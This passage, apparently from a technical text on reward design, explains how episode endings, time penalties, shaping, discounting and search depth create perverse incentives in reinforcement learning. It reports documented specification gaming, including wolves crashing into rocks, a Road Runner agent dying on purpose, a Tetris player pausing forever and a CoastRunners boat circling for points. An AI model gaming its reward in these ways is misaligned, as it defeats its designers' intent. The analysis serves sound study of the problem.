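Designers can also choose the value of the final state themselves, and they usually choose zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) argues that zero is neutral only if the rewards average zero, and that it can otherwise make learning collapse. It proposes a value that is deliberately too low, to encourage the agent to keep exploring.

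Giving every final state the same low value would not solve the Last Moment problem. All its episodes last until the time limit, so this adds the same number to each, and jumping on the last step still beats staying by 1 point. To change the ranking, the designers would have to value B at least 1.01 points below A, which they would do only if they already knew that B was a trap.

For the hopper, they might base the final value on the robot's height, so that a robot close to the ground at step 300 scores badly. This would discourage the dive, but it would also reward a robot that is upright at step 300 and so far off balance that it falls at step 310.

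## Incentives to end an episode early or never finish it

In the Last Moment problem, every episode lasted the same number of steps, whatever the agent did. In many other tasks, the episode ends when a robot falls, a player loses the last life or a boat crosses the finishing line. The agent then has some control over how many rewards it collects, so designers can change which behaviour scores best by adding the same number to every reward.

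### Adding a constant

Suppose designers add k points to the reward on every step. If every episode lasts T steps, every return rises by

k + γk + ... + γ^(T−1) k = k(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. All behaviours gain the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This is also true of a task that never ends, where every return rises by k / (1 − γ).

When episodes vary in length, longer ones collect any constant added to the per-step reward more often. For example, without discounting, one route to a goal might earn 8 points in 10 steps and another 10 points in 20 steps, so the longer route is better. If the designers subtract half a point per step to discourage delay, the shorter route scores 3 points and the longer one scores 0. Any penalty above 0.2 points per step makes the shorter route better.

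A finished episode can be treated as one that continues forever in an absorbing state, where every step earns zero. A time penalty lowers the reward everywhere except in that state, which makes ending the episode more attractive. Designers could cancel this effect by adding the missing constant to the final reward as a lump sum of k / (1 − γ), but that would also remove the incentive to finish sooner, which is the purpose of a time penalty. They usually want to cancel the effect only for bad endings, such as a crash.

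### The stopping rule

Suppose an agent earns c on every step and can end the episode at any time for a final reward F. Carrying on for ever is worth c / (1 − γ), so ending now is better when

F > c / (1 − γ).

The agent could also carry on for n steps and then stop. Writing C for c / (1 − γ), this is worth

C + γ^n (F − C).

As n grows, this value moves steadily from F towards C, so the agent should stop immediately if F is larger than C and never stop if F is smaller.

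With a reward of −0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total over an endless episode is −10. If the penalty for dying is only −5, an agent that expects no other reward scores higher by dying immediately. The penalty for dying has to be worse than −10 to prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.999, it has to be worse than −100, so designers who raise the discount factor to give later rewards more weight may also give the agent a reason to die. With no discounting and no time limit, no finite penalty is enough.

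If the reward per step is positive, the agent can have an incentive to keep the episode going. An agent that receives 0.1 points per step, with the same discount factor of 0.99, should avoid any goal that ends the episode and gives less than 10 points.

Most agents have better options than collecting the same reward forever, which is worth C. If an agent can reach a goal worth G points in n steps, the value of going there is C + γ^n (G − C), and the agent should compare this with F, the value of dying. The goal may therefore be worth pursuing when it is near, but dying may be better when the goal is far away or the agent doesn't know how to reach it.

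### Dying on purpose

A game of wolves and sheep seems to have given the wolves an incentive to end episodes early. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, which translates a Chinese news report, a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, and lost 1 point for hitting a rock and 0.1 points for each second it took to catch a sheep. The researchers trained the wolves for 20,000 iterations and found that the wolves were getting worse at hunting. The wolves had learned to run into a rock and die, because this lost them fewer points than chasing sheep. The rewards and repeated trials suggest that this was reinforcement learning.

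Hitting a rock loses a wolf 1 point, as much as ten seconds of chasing. As an illustration without discounting, suppose a wolf chases for 60 seconds and catches one sheep with probability p. Its expected score is 10p − 6, which is better than the −1 for hitting a rock only if p is above one half. A wolf that has just started learning will rarely do that well. But a wolf that was sure of a catch would score higher by hunting if the chase took less than 110 seconds, or about 79 seconds with a discount factor of 0.99 per second.

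So skilled hunting may well have earned more reward than crashing, as the designers intended. But crashing earned more than unskilled hunting, and a wolf that crashes straight away gets no practice. The weak optimiser in the racing example had the same problem, since an agent that started with slow driving could get stuck with hard driving. A larger penalty for hitting a rock would help, and so would a smaller time penalty during early training.

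Stories like this one deserve some caution because they usually circulate as informal anecdotes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems for that reason, 16 of them new and first-hand. The wolf story at least includes reward values, and the behaviour makes sense given those values.

A better-documented case comes from the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player flees a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that deep reinforcement learning agents are known to discover. The agent dies at a precise moment and so repeats part of level 1, where it earns more points than on level 2.

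Level 2 takes a long time to master. Suppose, for illustration, that a life spent repeating level 1 earns 1,000 points, while a life on level 2 earns a beginner 400 and an expert 3,000. A beginner scores more by dying on level 1 and repeating it, so it never practises level 2 enough to become an expert. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in.

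Unlike the wolf, the Road Runner agent benefits from the points it earns after it dies, when it repeats a section of the game. If the training program treated the loss of a life as a termination, those points would no longer count as a reward for dying, and the agent would gain nothing from the exploit. Saunders and colleagues used this setting for their Space Invaders agent.

They also tried a penalty for dying on level 1 of Road Runner that was 15,000 points larger than the best score of their unsupervised agents, so no later reward could make up for a death. The agent died much less often than one without the penalty, but its death rate did not seem to be approaching zero. In a similar experiment with Pong, they traced the remaining mistakes to forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid a mistake no longer receives the penalty, so its estimate of the penalty can drift until it makes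 the mistake again. Once the penalty is large enough to rank outcomes correctly, the remaining mistakes are a failure of learning, which an even larger penalty would not obviously fix.

### Circling for points

An agent has a reason never to finish an episode when ending it is worse than waiting. In 2013, Tom Murphy described a program that played Nintendo games. It was bad at Tetris, and just before losing, it paused the game and left it paused. In reinforcement learning terms, each paused step earned zero reward and losing earned a negative reward, so the best choice was to stay paused forever.

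Murphy's program did not use reinforcement learning. It found numbers in the game's memory that tended to go up in recordings of human play, then searched for button presses that would raise them. It had no per-step reward or discount factor, but the comparison between losing and waiting was the same.

An agent has an even stronger reason to stall if it can earn points in the meantime. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent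 more than human players.

Suppose the designers had added a bonus for finishing. If circling earns r points every k steps and T steps are left, the boat can earn about rT/k by circling until time runs out. Finishing now is better only if the bonus exceeds this amount. For example, with 30 points per circle, 60 steps per circle and 3,000 steps left, the bonus must be above 1,500. Without a time limit or discounting, T has no upper bound and no finite bonus is enough. An infinite bonus would cause the problems described earlier for infinite penalties.

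With a bonus of 2,000 points, finishing now scores more than circling until the end, but the boat scores even more by circling for most of the race and crossing the line just before time runs out. It then gets the bonus and nearly all the points for circling. This is another last-moment strategy, and a larger fixed bonus doesn't remove it.

Discounting can, because it makes the bonus worth less the longer the boat waits. If the points for each circle arrive when the boat completes it, circling for ever is worth

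rγ^k / (1 − γ^k),

or about 36 points with a discount factor of 0.99. A boat right next to the line will finish at once for any bonus above that. A boat 300 steps away needs a bonus of about 740 points, ignoring any targets on the way, because discounting shrinks the bonus to about 5 per cent of its size over that distance. A bonus that works near the line may therefore fail in the lagoon.

The designers could instead penalize the boat for every step it takes. Circling earns half a point per step, so with a penalty of 0.6 the boat would lose 0.1 points per step by circling. But a boat 300 steps from the line would then lose 180 points getting there. If it could end the race by crashing without a penalty, it would do so unless the finishing bonus was above 180. The step penalty that discourages stalling gives the boat the same reason to crash as the wolf had, so designers have to check for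 both stalling and crashing.

### Rewarding progress safely

Designers often use reward shaping, which rewards progress toward a goal, because an agent rewarded only at the finish may never reach it by trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues treat the CoastRunners targets as badly designed shaping, although the points came from the game's own scoring system. They note that shaping can change the best policy if it is not "potential-based".

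In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. To use illustrative numbers again, if each metre closer is worth 1 point, a circle that takes the bicycle 40 metres nearer and then 40 metres further away earns 40 points every time.

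The obvious repair is to take the points back when the bicycle rides away. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general rule in 1999. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards are

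(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + ... = γ^n Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy and cannot change their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of shaping that depends only on states and actions is safe in every environment.

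Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres. Without discounting, a bicycle that circles 40 metres closer to the goal and back again earns 40 points and then loses them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bicycle that stands still 100 metres from the goal earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per step. If it stands there for ever, its discounted total is 100 points, the same as if it rides to the goal at any speed, so only the ordinary reward for arriving makes riding there better than standing still.

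When episodes end, shaping needs one more condition, which Marek Grześ set out in 2017: the potential must be zero in the final state. Otherwise, the term γ^n Φ(sₙ) remains after an ending at step n, and it can differ between policies. Suppose a boat's potential is the percentage of the course it has completed, and γ is 0.99. A boat that crashes after 100 steps at the 60 per cent mark keeps 0.99^100 × 60, or about 22 points, while one that waits at the start keeps none. If the ordinary reward for both is zero, the shaping has made crashing better than waiting.

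Setting the potential of every end state to zero solves this. The step on which the boat crashes then earns γ × 0 − 60 = −60 points, which exactly cancels what it gained from the shaping. Similarly, a boat with a potential of 99 loses 99 points on the step that takes it over the finishing line. This loss cancels earlier shaping rewards rather than penalizing the win, and the ordinary reward for finishing has to make winning worthwhile.

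When a time limit is only a convenience, a learner that bootstraps from the last state should keep that state's potential, because its value estimate already accounts for future shaping rewards. If the learner instead treats the limit as a real ending, that potential must be set to zero.

### What episode length reveals in imitation learning

OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one way to avoid the CoastRunners problem. Most people would try to complete the course, so an agent that imitated them would too. But some algorithms turn the demonstrations into a reward for each step, whose sign can matter more than what the demonstrator did.

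In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. A common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is always positive, which gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode. Another choice, log D, is always negative, so the agent has an incentive to end the episode.

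*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect of the positive reward with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could return from state 2 to state 1 once and then repeat the expert's path. The step back earns almost no reward, since the expert never makes it, but the imitator is rewarded twice for going from state 1 to state 2.

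With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route is better only if the step from state 1 to state 2 earns less than about 2 per cent of what the step to the goal earns. For a fully trained classifier, Kostrikov and colleagues give D = 1/2 for the first step and 2/3 for the second, so the first earns about 63 per cent as much as the second, and the detour raises the return by about 37 per cent. An agent that maximises this reward will not copy the expert, even though the classifier is perfectly trained.

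In their most striking experiment, they trained an agent to control Hopper, a one-legged robot, without any expert demonstrations. They fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every step, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent trained by behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward was enough to train the agent to keep it upright.

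The same bias is harmful when speed matters. Kostrikov and colleagues also used demonstrations by people wearing virtual reality headsets to train a simulated robot arm to reach a block in as few frames as possible, or to push one block next to another. With the positive reward and no correction for episode endings, the agent completely failed to imitate the demonstrators, even with 600 demonstrations.

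A third reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it doesn't remove the problem. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early instead of improving.

Kostrikov and colleagues trace these failures to the zero reward that the algorithms assign to the absorbing state without anyone having chosen it. They let the classifier learn a reward for that state too. If the expert's episodes end because the expert has reached the goal, being in the absorbing state looks expert-like and earns a high reward. The final step is then worth

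r + γr* / (1 − γ),

where r is its ordinary reward and r* is the learned reward for the absorbing state. This is the lump sum that cancels a constant, except that the algorithm estimates it from demonstrations. In practice, adding the lump sum directly made training much less stable, so they marked the absorbing state with an extra input and let the agent learn its value in the usual way. The corrected agent quickly learned the robot arm tasks.

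### Keeping the length fixed

Correcting the reward doesn't make such tasks a fair test of imitation. The documentation for a software library called imitation, which learns rewards and behaviour from people, argues that the rule for ending an episode already reveals much of the goal. In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only whether the reward per step should be positive or negative. Learned rewards for absorbing states merely let all algorithms exploit the information in the ending rule equally well.

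The library's developers therefore recommend testing these algorithms on episodes of fixed length. A fallen pole then stays on the ground until time runs out, and the agent has to learn from the demonstrations that this is bad. Any constant in the reward adds the same amount to every return, so a bias towards positive or negative rewards no longer helps. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used fixed-length episodes for the same reason, so that human feedback was the agent's only guide to the task. By default, the library raises an error if a user trains GAIL or a similar algorithm on episodes of varying length. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from individual steps and doesn't add up rewards.

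The developers allow episodes of varying length in a few cases. Researchers need them to study the bias itself, and programmers can use them to check that their code runs. The developers also allow them for tasks with a trivial ending rule and a complicated goal, such as a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. The robot learns very little about solving the cube from knowing that it should stay upright, but the developers still want researchers to disclose this extra information.

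Fixed-length episodes also have drawbacks. Training takes longer because the agent spends many steps in situations it can no longer affect, such as lying on the floor. The time limit also brings back the problems of the previous section, including the dive at the end of Hopper's run, unless the learner handles it correctly. Outside a simulation, a broken robot cannot continue until the time limit. Fixed lengths are therefore more useful for comparing algorithms than for removing every incentive to stop early.

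### Violations that shorten the horizon

Designers can also end an episode to punish an agent for breaking a rule. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gentler version, in which a violation reduces the agent's chance of "surviving" the step. The simulation continues, but the training objective gives later rewards less weight, as if the agent might not have survived to collect them.

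Each step has a continuation probability α between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the agent breaks no rule, and in the experiments it falls exponentially with the size of the violation. The method multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by α. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so that its future is worth 100 points. A single violation with α = 0.9 reduces this to

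0.9 × (1 + 0.99 × 100) = 90.

An agent that commits the same violation on every step gets only 0.9 / (1 − 0.891), or about 8.3 points.

If the agent loses 1 point per step instead, its future is worth −100 points, and the same violation raises it to −90. Violating the rule on every step raises it to −8.3. The intended punishment has become a reward, for the same reason the wolf ran into the rock. In general, a violation multiplies the value of everything from that step on by α, which is a punishment if that value is positive and a reward if it is negative.

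Milosevic and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that rewards are never negative. In test tasks that do have negative rewards, they add 0.1 to the reward on every step during training. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds 10 points to a future without violations, which equals the threshold in the stopping rule for a time penalty of 0.1. A state worth −5 points becomes worth 5, so a violation would lower the expected return. A state worth −30 only rises to −20, and a violation with α = 0.9 would still raise the expected return by 2 points. Whether the shift is large enough depends on how low the agent's expected return is, and it may be lowest at the start of training.

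The choice of constant also matters in their main experiment, which trained simulated humans to walk with little muscular effort while respecting limits on speed, joint forces and impact with the ground. The reward was 1 minus effort. Dropping the 1 would not change how the walkers rank in episodes of fixed length. Here, it would make all future rewards negative, so a walker could improve its score by breaking the limits. The extra 1 point per step rewards the walker for surviving.

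On the most complex body, with 90 muscles, the method produced walking that matched human data about as closely as an existing method designed for the task did (62.9 against 64.6 per cent). The new method reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million.

The results on eight standard safety tasks were mixed. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, one version of the method cut the average cost of violations from 979 to 1.6, below the limit of 25, but the reward fell from 8,654 to 2,021. On two of the eight tasks, neither version met the limit within a million steps.

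Shortening the horizon also limits how severe a punishment can be, because α cannot fall below zero. With one of the settings used in these tests, a violation of size 5 leaves an α of about 0.011, and a violation of size 500 leaves an α of almost zero. If the agent's future is worth 100 points, the two punishments differ by only about 1 point, so the agent has little more reason to avoid the far worse violation than the smaller one. A capped penalty has the same problem. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the average chance of survival can stay the same while the expected total of violations grows without bound. When a task needs a guarantee, they recommend adding methods that block unsafe actions, or using those methods instead.

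## Discounting and limited search depth

Ordinary discounting shortens an agent's horizon even when the agent breaks no rules. It works like the random stopping times described earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent acts as if it had a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step, which would give it an average lifespan of 100 steps. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) makes this comparison between discounting and a chance of death.

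### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The average lifetime in this comparison, 1 / (1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is the usual measure of an agent's effective horizon, but rewards beyond it still count towards the return. If every step offers the same reward, the first n steps contribute a share 1 − γ^n of the total return. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps contribute half the return and the first 100 contribute 63 per cent.

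Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the point by which half of the total discount weight on future rewards has accumulated. He estimates that an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 can't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. He also notes that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. A horizon of five moves is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

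These horizons are measured in steps, so their length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. If a robot chooses 50 actions per second, a discount factor of 0.99 gives it an effective horizon of two seconds. Doubling the rate to 100 actions per second cuts the horizon to one second, unless the designers also raise the discount factor to about 0.995.

Suppose an action earns 1 point now and causes a loss of 10 points n steps later. Without discounting, it costs 9 points overall, however long the delay. With discounting, the agent gains by taking the action if 10γ^n is less than 1, or

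n > ln 10 / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 0.99, the agent turns the action down if the loss comes within 229 steps and accepts it if the loss comes later. The table gives this crossover for larger losses and other discount factors, always for a gain of 1 point now.

| Later loss | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 22 steps | 229 steps | 2,301 steps |
| 1,000 points | 66 steps | 687 steps | 6,904 steps |
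| 1,000,000 points | 131 steps | 1,375 steps | 13,809 steps |

A larger penalty helps little because the crossover delay grows with the logarithm of the penalty. Making the penalty 100,000 times larger makes the delay only six times longer, while raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it ten times longer.

### Paying to delay harm

In that example, the agent accepts later harm because it comes with an immediate gain. Discounting can also lead an agent to give up points to delay harm.

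Suppose a maintenance robot has to deal with a cracked pump. Replacing the pump costs 10 points. A patch costs 1 point and lasts 11 steps, after which the robot faces the same choice again. With a discount factor of 0.99, patching the pump for ever costs

1 / (1 − 0.99^11) = 9.6 points,

so the robot never replaces it. Over 1,100 steps, it spends 100 points on patches to avoid a cost of 10. If the designers count every step equally and need the pump for that long, this is a ranking reversal, and a strong optimiser will find it.

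An agent that takes 1 point now and loses 10 points later leaves a large loss in the records for somebody to investigate. The robot's patching may be harder to notice because it leaves only a long series of small, reasonable-looking repairs. With a discount factor of 0.999, the discounted loss from patching forever would be about 91 points, and the robot would replace the pump at once.

### How close to 1 is close enough

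In a finite problem, these reversals no longer change which policy ranks first once the discount factor is high enough. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that any task with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that, once γ is close enough to 1, an optimal policy stays optimal as γ increases further toward 1. For a fixed policy, the returns from the various states solve a set of linear equations that involve γ, so each return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns from a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. It is enough to consider policies that pick one fixed action in each state, and there are finitely many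 of these, so two policies can switch order at only finitely many values of γ below 1. Above the largest of these values, the order no longer changes, so a policy that is optimal there remains optimal.

The racing car's break-even discount factor of about 0.55 is one such crossing point. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a value above which any policy that is optimal at one discount factor is also optimal at every higher one, and prove that every finite task has one.

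But a designer has to pick a specific value of γ, and the threshold can be very close to 1 even in a tiny task. Suppose an agent can either take 1 point and stop or earn 0.001 points per step forever. Under the stopping rule, it should continue only if γ is above 0.999. If the reward per step is a millionth of a point, γ has to be above 0.999999.

Random transitions can raise the threshold further. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study two-player games, which include single-agent tasks as a special case. They report that when transitions are random, the effective horizon needed can be of the order of 2^(n/3) steps for n states. Ignoring constant factors, that is about a thousand steps for 30 states and a billion for 90. These are worst cases, and an ordinary task may need far fewer. But to calculate a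 safe value, a designer needs to know the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and people usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know those probabilities.

Choosing an extremely high discount factor as a precaution creates other problems. For some learning methods, the known bounds on how much data they need grow with the cube of 1 / (1 − γ), so going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the bound by a thousand. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) adds that computers have limited precision, so a discount factor too close to 1 may lead the program to use a coarser criterion, such as the average reward per step. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a discount factor of 0.99999999 rounds to 1. The average reward over an infinite run ignores rewards in any finite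 period, so a policy that loses 10 points at the start and then earns 1 point per step forever has the same average as one that skips the loss.

### Discounted training, undiscounted scoring

Designers often discount rewards just to stabilize learning, then judge the agent by its undiscounted score. If the discount factor is too low, even perfect training will produce an agent that scores lower than it could have.

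Suppose a language model can solve a problem 90 per cent of the time in 100 steps, or 85 per cent of the time in 20 steps, and a correct answer earns 1 point at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the longer attempt has an expected discounted return of 0.9 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.33, and the shorter one 0.85 × 0.99^20 ≈ 0.70. Training therefore favours the shorter attempt, which lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points even though the learning algorithm is working correctly. The longer attempt has the higher return only if the discount factor is above about 0.9993.

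This is a mistake only if the designers don't care about speed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that they can favour speed and still reach the best achievable score, at least in theory. Each problem is a task of finite length, so for any finite set of candidate policies it has a Blackwell threshold below 1, above which an optimal policy is also optimal without discounting. For a finite set of problems, the highest of these thresholds works for all of them. A discount factor above it changes the choice only between policies with the same undiscounted score, favouring the one that earns its reward sooner.

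The hardest problem in the set may determine the discount factor for all the others. If thousands of extra steps on one problem raise the chance of success by a fraction of a per cent, the threshold for the discount factor will be extremely close to 1. A discount factor that is high enough for the training problems may be too low for a new one.

### Requirements with no end date

In Blackwell's result, the discount factor depends on the task, which is fixed in advance. A designer who doesn't know the task's transition probabilities has to choose the discount factor without them, and this matters for requirements such as "never enter this state".

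Suppose an agent must keep a tank from ever bursting. Replacing the tank's valve carries a 2 per cent risk of bursting it immediately, but makes it permanently safe if it survives. Keeping the old valve carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a burst at every step. Over unlimited time, a tank with the old valve is certain to burst, so the agent should replace the valve.

With a penalty of P points for a burst and no other rewards, replacing the valve has an expected return of −0.02P. If q is the risk per step of keeping it, the expected return of keeping it is

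−Pq / (1 − γ(1 − q)),

which comes to about −0.0099P for γ = 0.99. The agent keeps the old valve. A larger penalty makes no difference, since P multiplies both returns. A discount factor above about 0.9951 would make replacement better, but if the risk per step were one in a million, it would have to be above about 0.99995. For any discount factor the designers choose, a small enough risk per step makes the agent choose wrongly.

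Could a cleverer reward solve this? Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it cannot in general. They score a policy by the probability that an endless run meets the requirement, and allow any discounted reward, including one that depends on everything that has happened so far. Their proof concerns the requirement "eventually reach this state", but they say that it can easily be modified for safety. Applied to the tank, the argument goes as follows:

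1. If the old valve never fails, keeping it is best, because replacing it carries a 2 per cent risk for no benefit. The reward must therefore give keeping the valve a higher return, by some margin.
2. Because of discounting, all the rewards after some step t add up to only a small part of that margin.
3. Now suppose the valve can fail, but so rarely that it almost certainly lasts beyond step t. The expected return of keeping it hardly changes, so keeping it still has the higher return.
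4. But the tank is now certain to burst eventually, so replacing the valve is best. The reward has given the wrong answer.

The probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the risk per step is above zero. The discounted return changes smoothly with that risk, so no discounted reward can reproduce the drop.

The average reward per step can express the goal of never letting the tank burst. Suppose the agent earns 1 point on every step until the tank bursts and nothing afterwards. Over an endless run, the average is 1 if the tank never bursts and 0 if it does, however late. The expected average therefore equals the probability that the tank never bursts, which is 0.98 for replacing the valve and 0 for keeping it. This reward requires one extra piece of state to record whether the tank has burst. Alur and colleagues prove that average rewards of this kind work for both "never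 enter" and "eventually reach" goals.

Average rewards don't work for every requirement. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a charging station forever, and earns 1 point per visit. One policy has a 99 per cent chance of visiting on every step and a 1 per cent chance of getting permanently stuck. Another is certain to visit once every 1,000 steps. The second policy always meets the requirement, but its average reward is 0.001 per step, compared with 0.99 for the first. Alur and colleagues prove that no single rule for assigning average rewards, even one with a finite memory of past events, handles this requirement in every environment. They leave open whether designers could always find a suitable rule for a particular set of states and actions.

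Another possible reply is to add states that record which parts of a requirement the agent has already met, so that an ordinary reward can depend on the past. A program can add these states to the original task without knowing the transition probabilities. Some methods of this kind are correct for a high enough discount factor, but provide no way to calculate how high it must be. Alur and colleagues also prove that no such construction can turn "never enter" into a discounted reward and guarantee that policies nearly optimal for the reward are also nearly optimal for the requirement.

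Using average reward as the objective removes the bias from discounting, but the agent still has to learn which valve is safe. It would need about a billion steps of experience to tell a valve that never fails from one that fails once in a billion steps. Alur and colleagues show that, for this reason, no learning algorithm can guarantee a limit on how often it proposes a poor policy if that limit depends only on the size of the task and the required accuracy.

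Designers can often give the requirement an end date, which makes the time limit part of the task and lets the agent add up penalties without discounting. If the tank will be in use for 100 steps, the old valve has about a 1 per cent chance of bursting it, and the agent should keep the valve. If the tank will be in use for 10,000 steps, the chance is 63 per cent, and the agent should replace the valve.

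### The horizon effect in chess

A program that plans by searching has a different kind of horizon. A chess program considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, up to a fixed number of plies (single moves by either player). It then scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, mainly by counting the pieces left, and picks the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best replies.

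*Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named the horizon effect, which comes from the interaction between how a chess program evaluates positions and its rule for ending the search. A loss that falls after the last ply searched doesn't enter the score, so the program can improve its score by inserting moves that delay the loss past that point.

His 1974 thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example with a three-ply search, and *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives the moves in modern notation. White has a bishop on a4 that Black's pawns are about to trap and capture. If the bishop retreats with 1.Bb3, Black plays 1...c4 and wins it, and the search finds this loss. The search also finds a move that scores better, 1.e5, which attacks a knight. Black replies 1...dxe5, taking a pawn, and White plays 2.Bb3. The search has now reached three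 plies, and the bishop is still on the board with no capture that wins it, so the program counts the bishop as saved and a pawn as lost.

On the next turn, the program's search finds the threat of c4 again. It plays 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, giving up a rook for a bishop to push the threat back beyond its search depth. Black can still play c4 and win the trapped bishop.

With the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a bishop and 5 for a rook, White would have lost about 3 points by giving up the bishop at the start. Instead, White loses 1 and 2 points on the two diversions and then loses the bishop anyway, for a total of 6, not counting any pawn White can take with the doomed bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

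People learned to exploit the horizon effect. Friedel describes a 1983 test against a popular chess computer. He was losing but could capture a trapped black knight. Taking it at once would have left the computer with an easy win, so he moved his king away instead. The computer then gave up pawns to "save" the knight, losing enough of them for a draw.

Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early because its search doesn't reach the larger gain available later. In one position, White has a pawn close to promotion. Pushing it at once wins a knight for the pawn within three plies. Two quiet bishop moves would force the pawn to promotion without letting Black give up the knight for it, but the program doesn't search that far and takes the smaller gain.

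### Searching until the position is quiet

The standard remedy is quiescence search. When the program reaches its depth limit, it keeps following captures until none of them would change the material balance, then scores the position. This stops it from taking a defended rook with its queen and ending the calculation just before it loses the queen.

The program in Berliner's example already used quiescence search, but it failed because c4 is not a capture. The pawn only attacks the bishop, and the capture comes a move later. Programmers could add attacks on trapped pieces to the moves the search follows, but a threat might also take two quiet moves to carry out, and following every quiet move would amount to a deeper full search.

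Another method of the time extended the most promising line by two plies to check that its advantage lasted. This would catch the threat of c4 in the example but, as Berliner notes, it fails against threats that take two moves or more. He concluded that shifting the horizon isn't enough, and built a program whose search stopped when it had resolved the issues in a position rather than at a fixed depth. It regularly searched 10 plies deep, compared with 5 for the best programs of the day, and solved many tactical problems, but it didn't play complete games well.

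In a 1992 passage quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, Tony Marsland called the horizon effect an unresolved defect. Faster computers have since made the old examples harmless. Friedel wanted to show readers how a 1983 program would throw away one of his won positions, but a modern engine won it even when he limited it to a thousandth of a second per move.

### When a planning error becomes gaming

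In Berliner's example, sacrificing pieces to hide a loss is a planning error, although it resembles specification gaming. The program's goal is to win under the rules of chess, and the three-ply score is only its estimate of how well it is doing. A deeper search would improve the estimate and remove the error, just as better training would fix a car that drives hard even though its objective favours steady driving.

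The same sacrifice becomes specification gaming if the three-ply score is the objective. Suppose designers train a network to choose chess moves and, to avoid waiting for the end of the game, reward each move by the piece count after three plies of best play. Playing e5 then earns more than accepting the loss of the bishop. A larger or longer-trained network would find such moves more reliably, but it would play better only if the designers changed the reward, for example to the result of the game.

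### A horizon that keeps moving

A program that searches three plies ahead on every turn never reaches its horizon, because the horizon moves forward with each turn. Hutter shows that such an agent can postpone a reward forever.

In one example, an agent can collect a reward only once. If it collects at step k, it receives (k − 1)/k points, so the reward grows from 0 to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, always below 1. Suppose the agent looks only at the present step and the next one. At step 2, it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 by waiting, so it waits. The next reward is always slightly larger, so the agent never collects and its total is zero. Looking further ahead doesn't help, since with a horizon of 100 steps it would always plan to collect 99 steps later.

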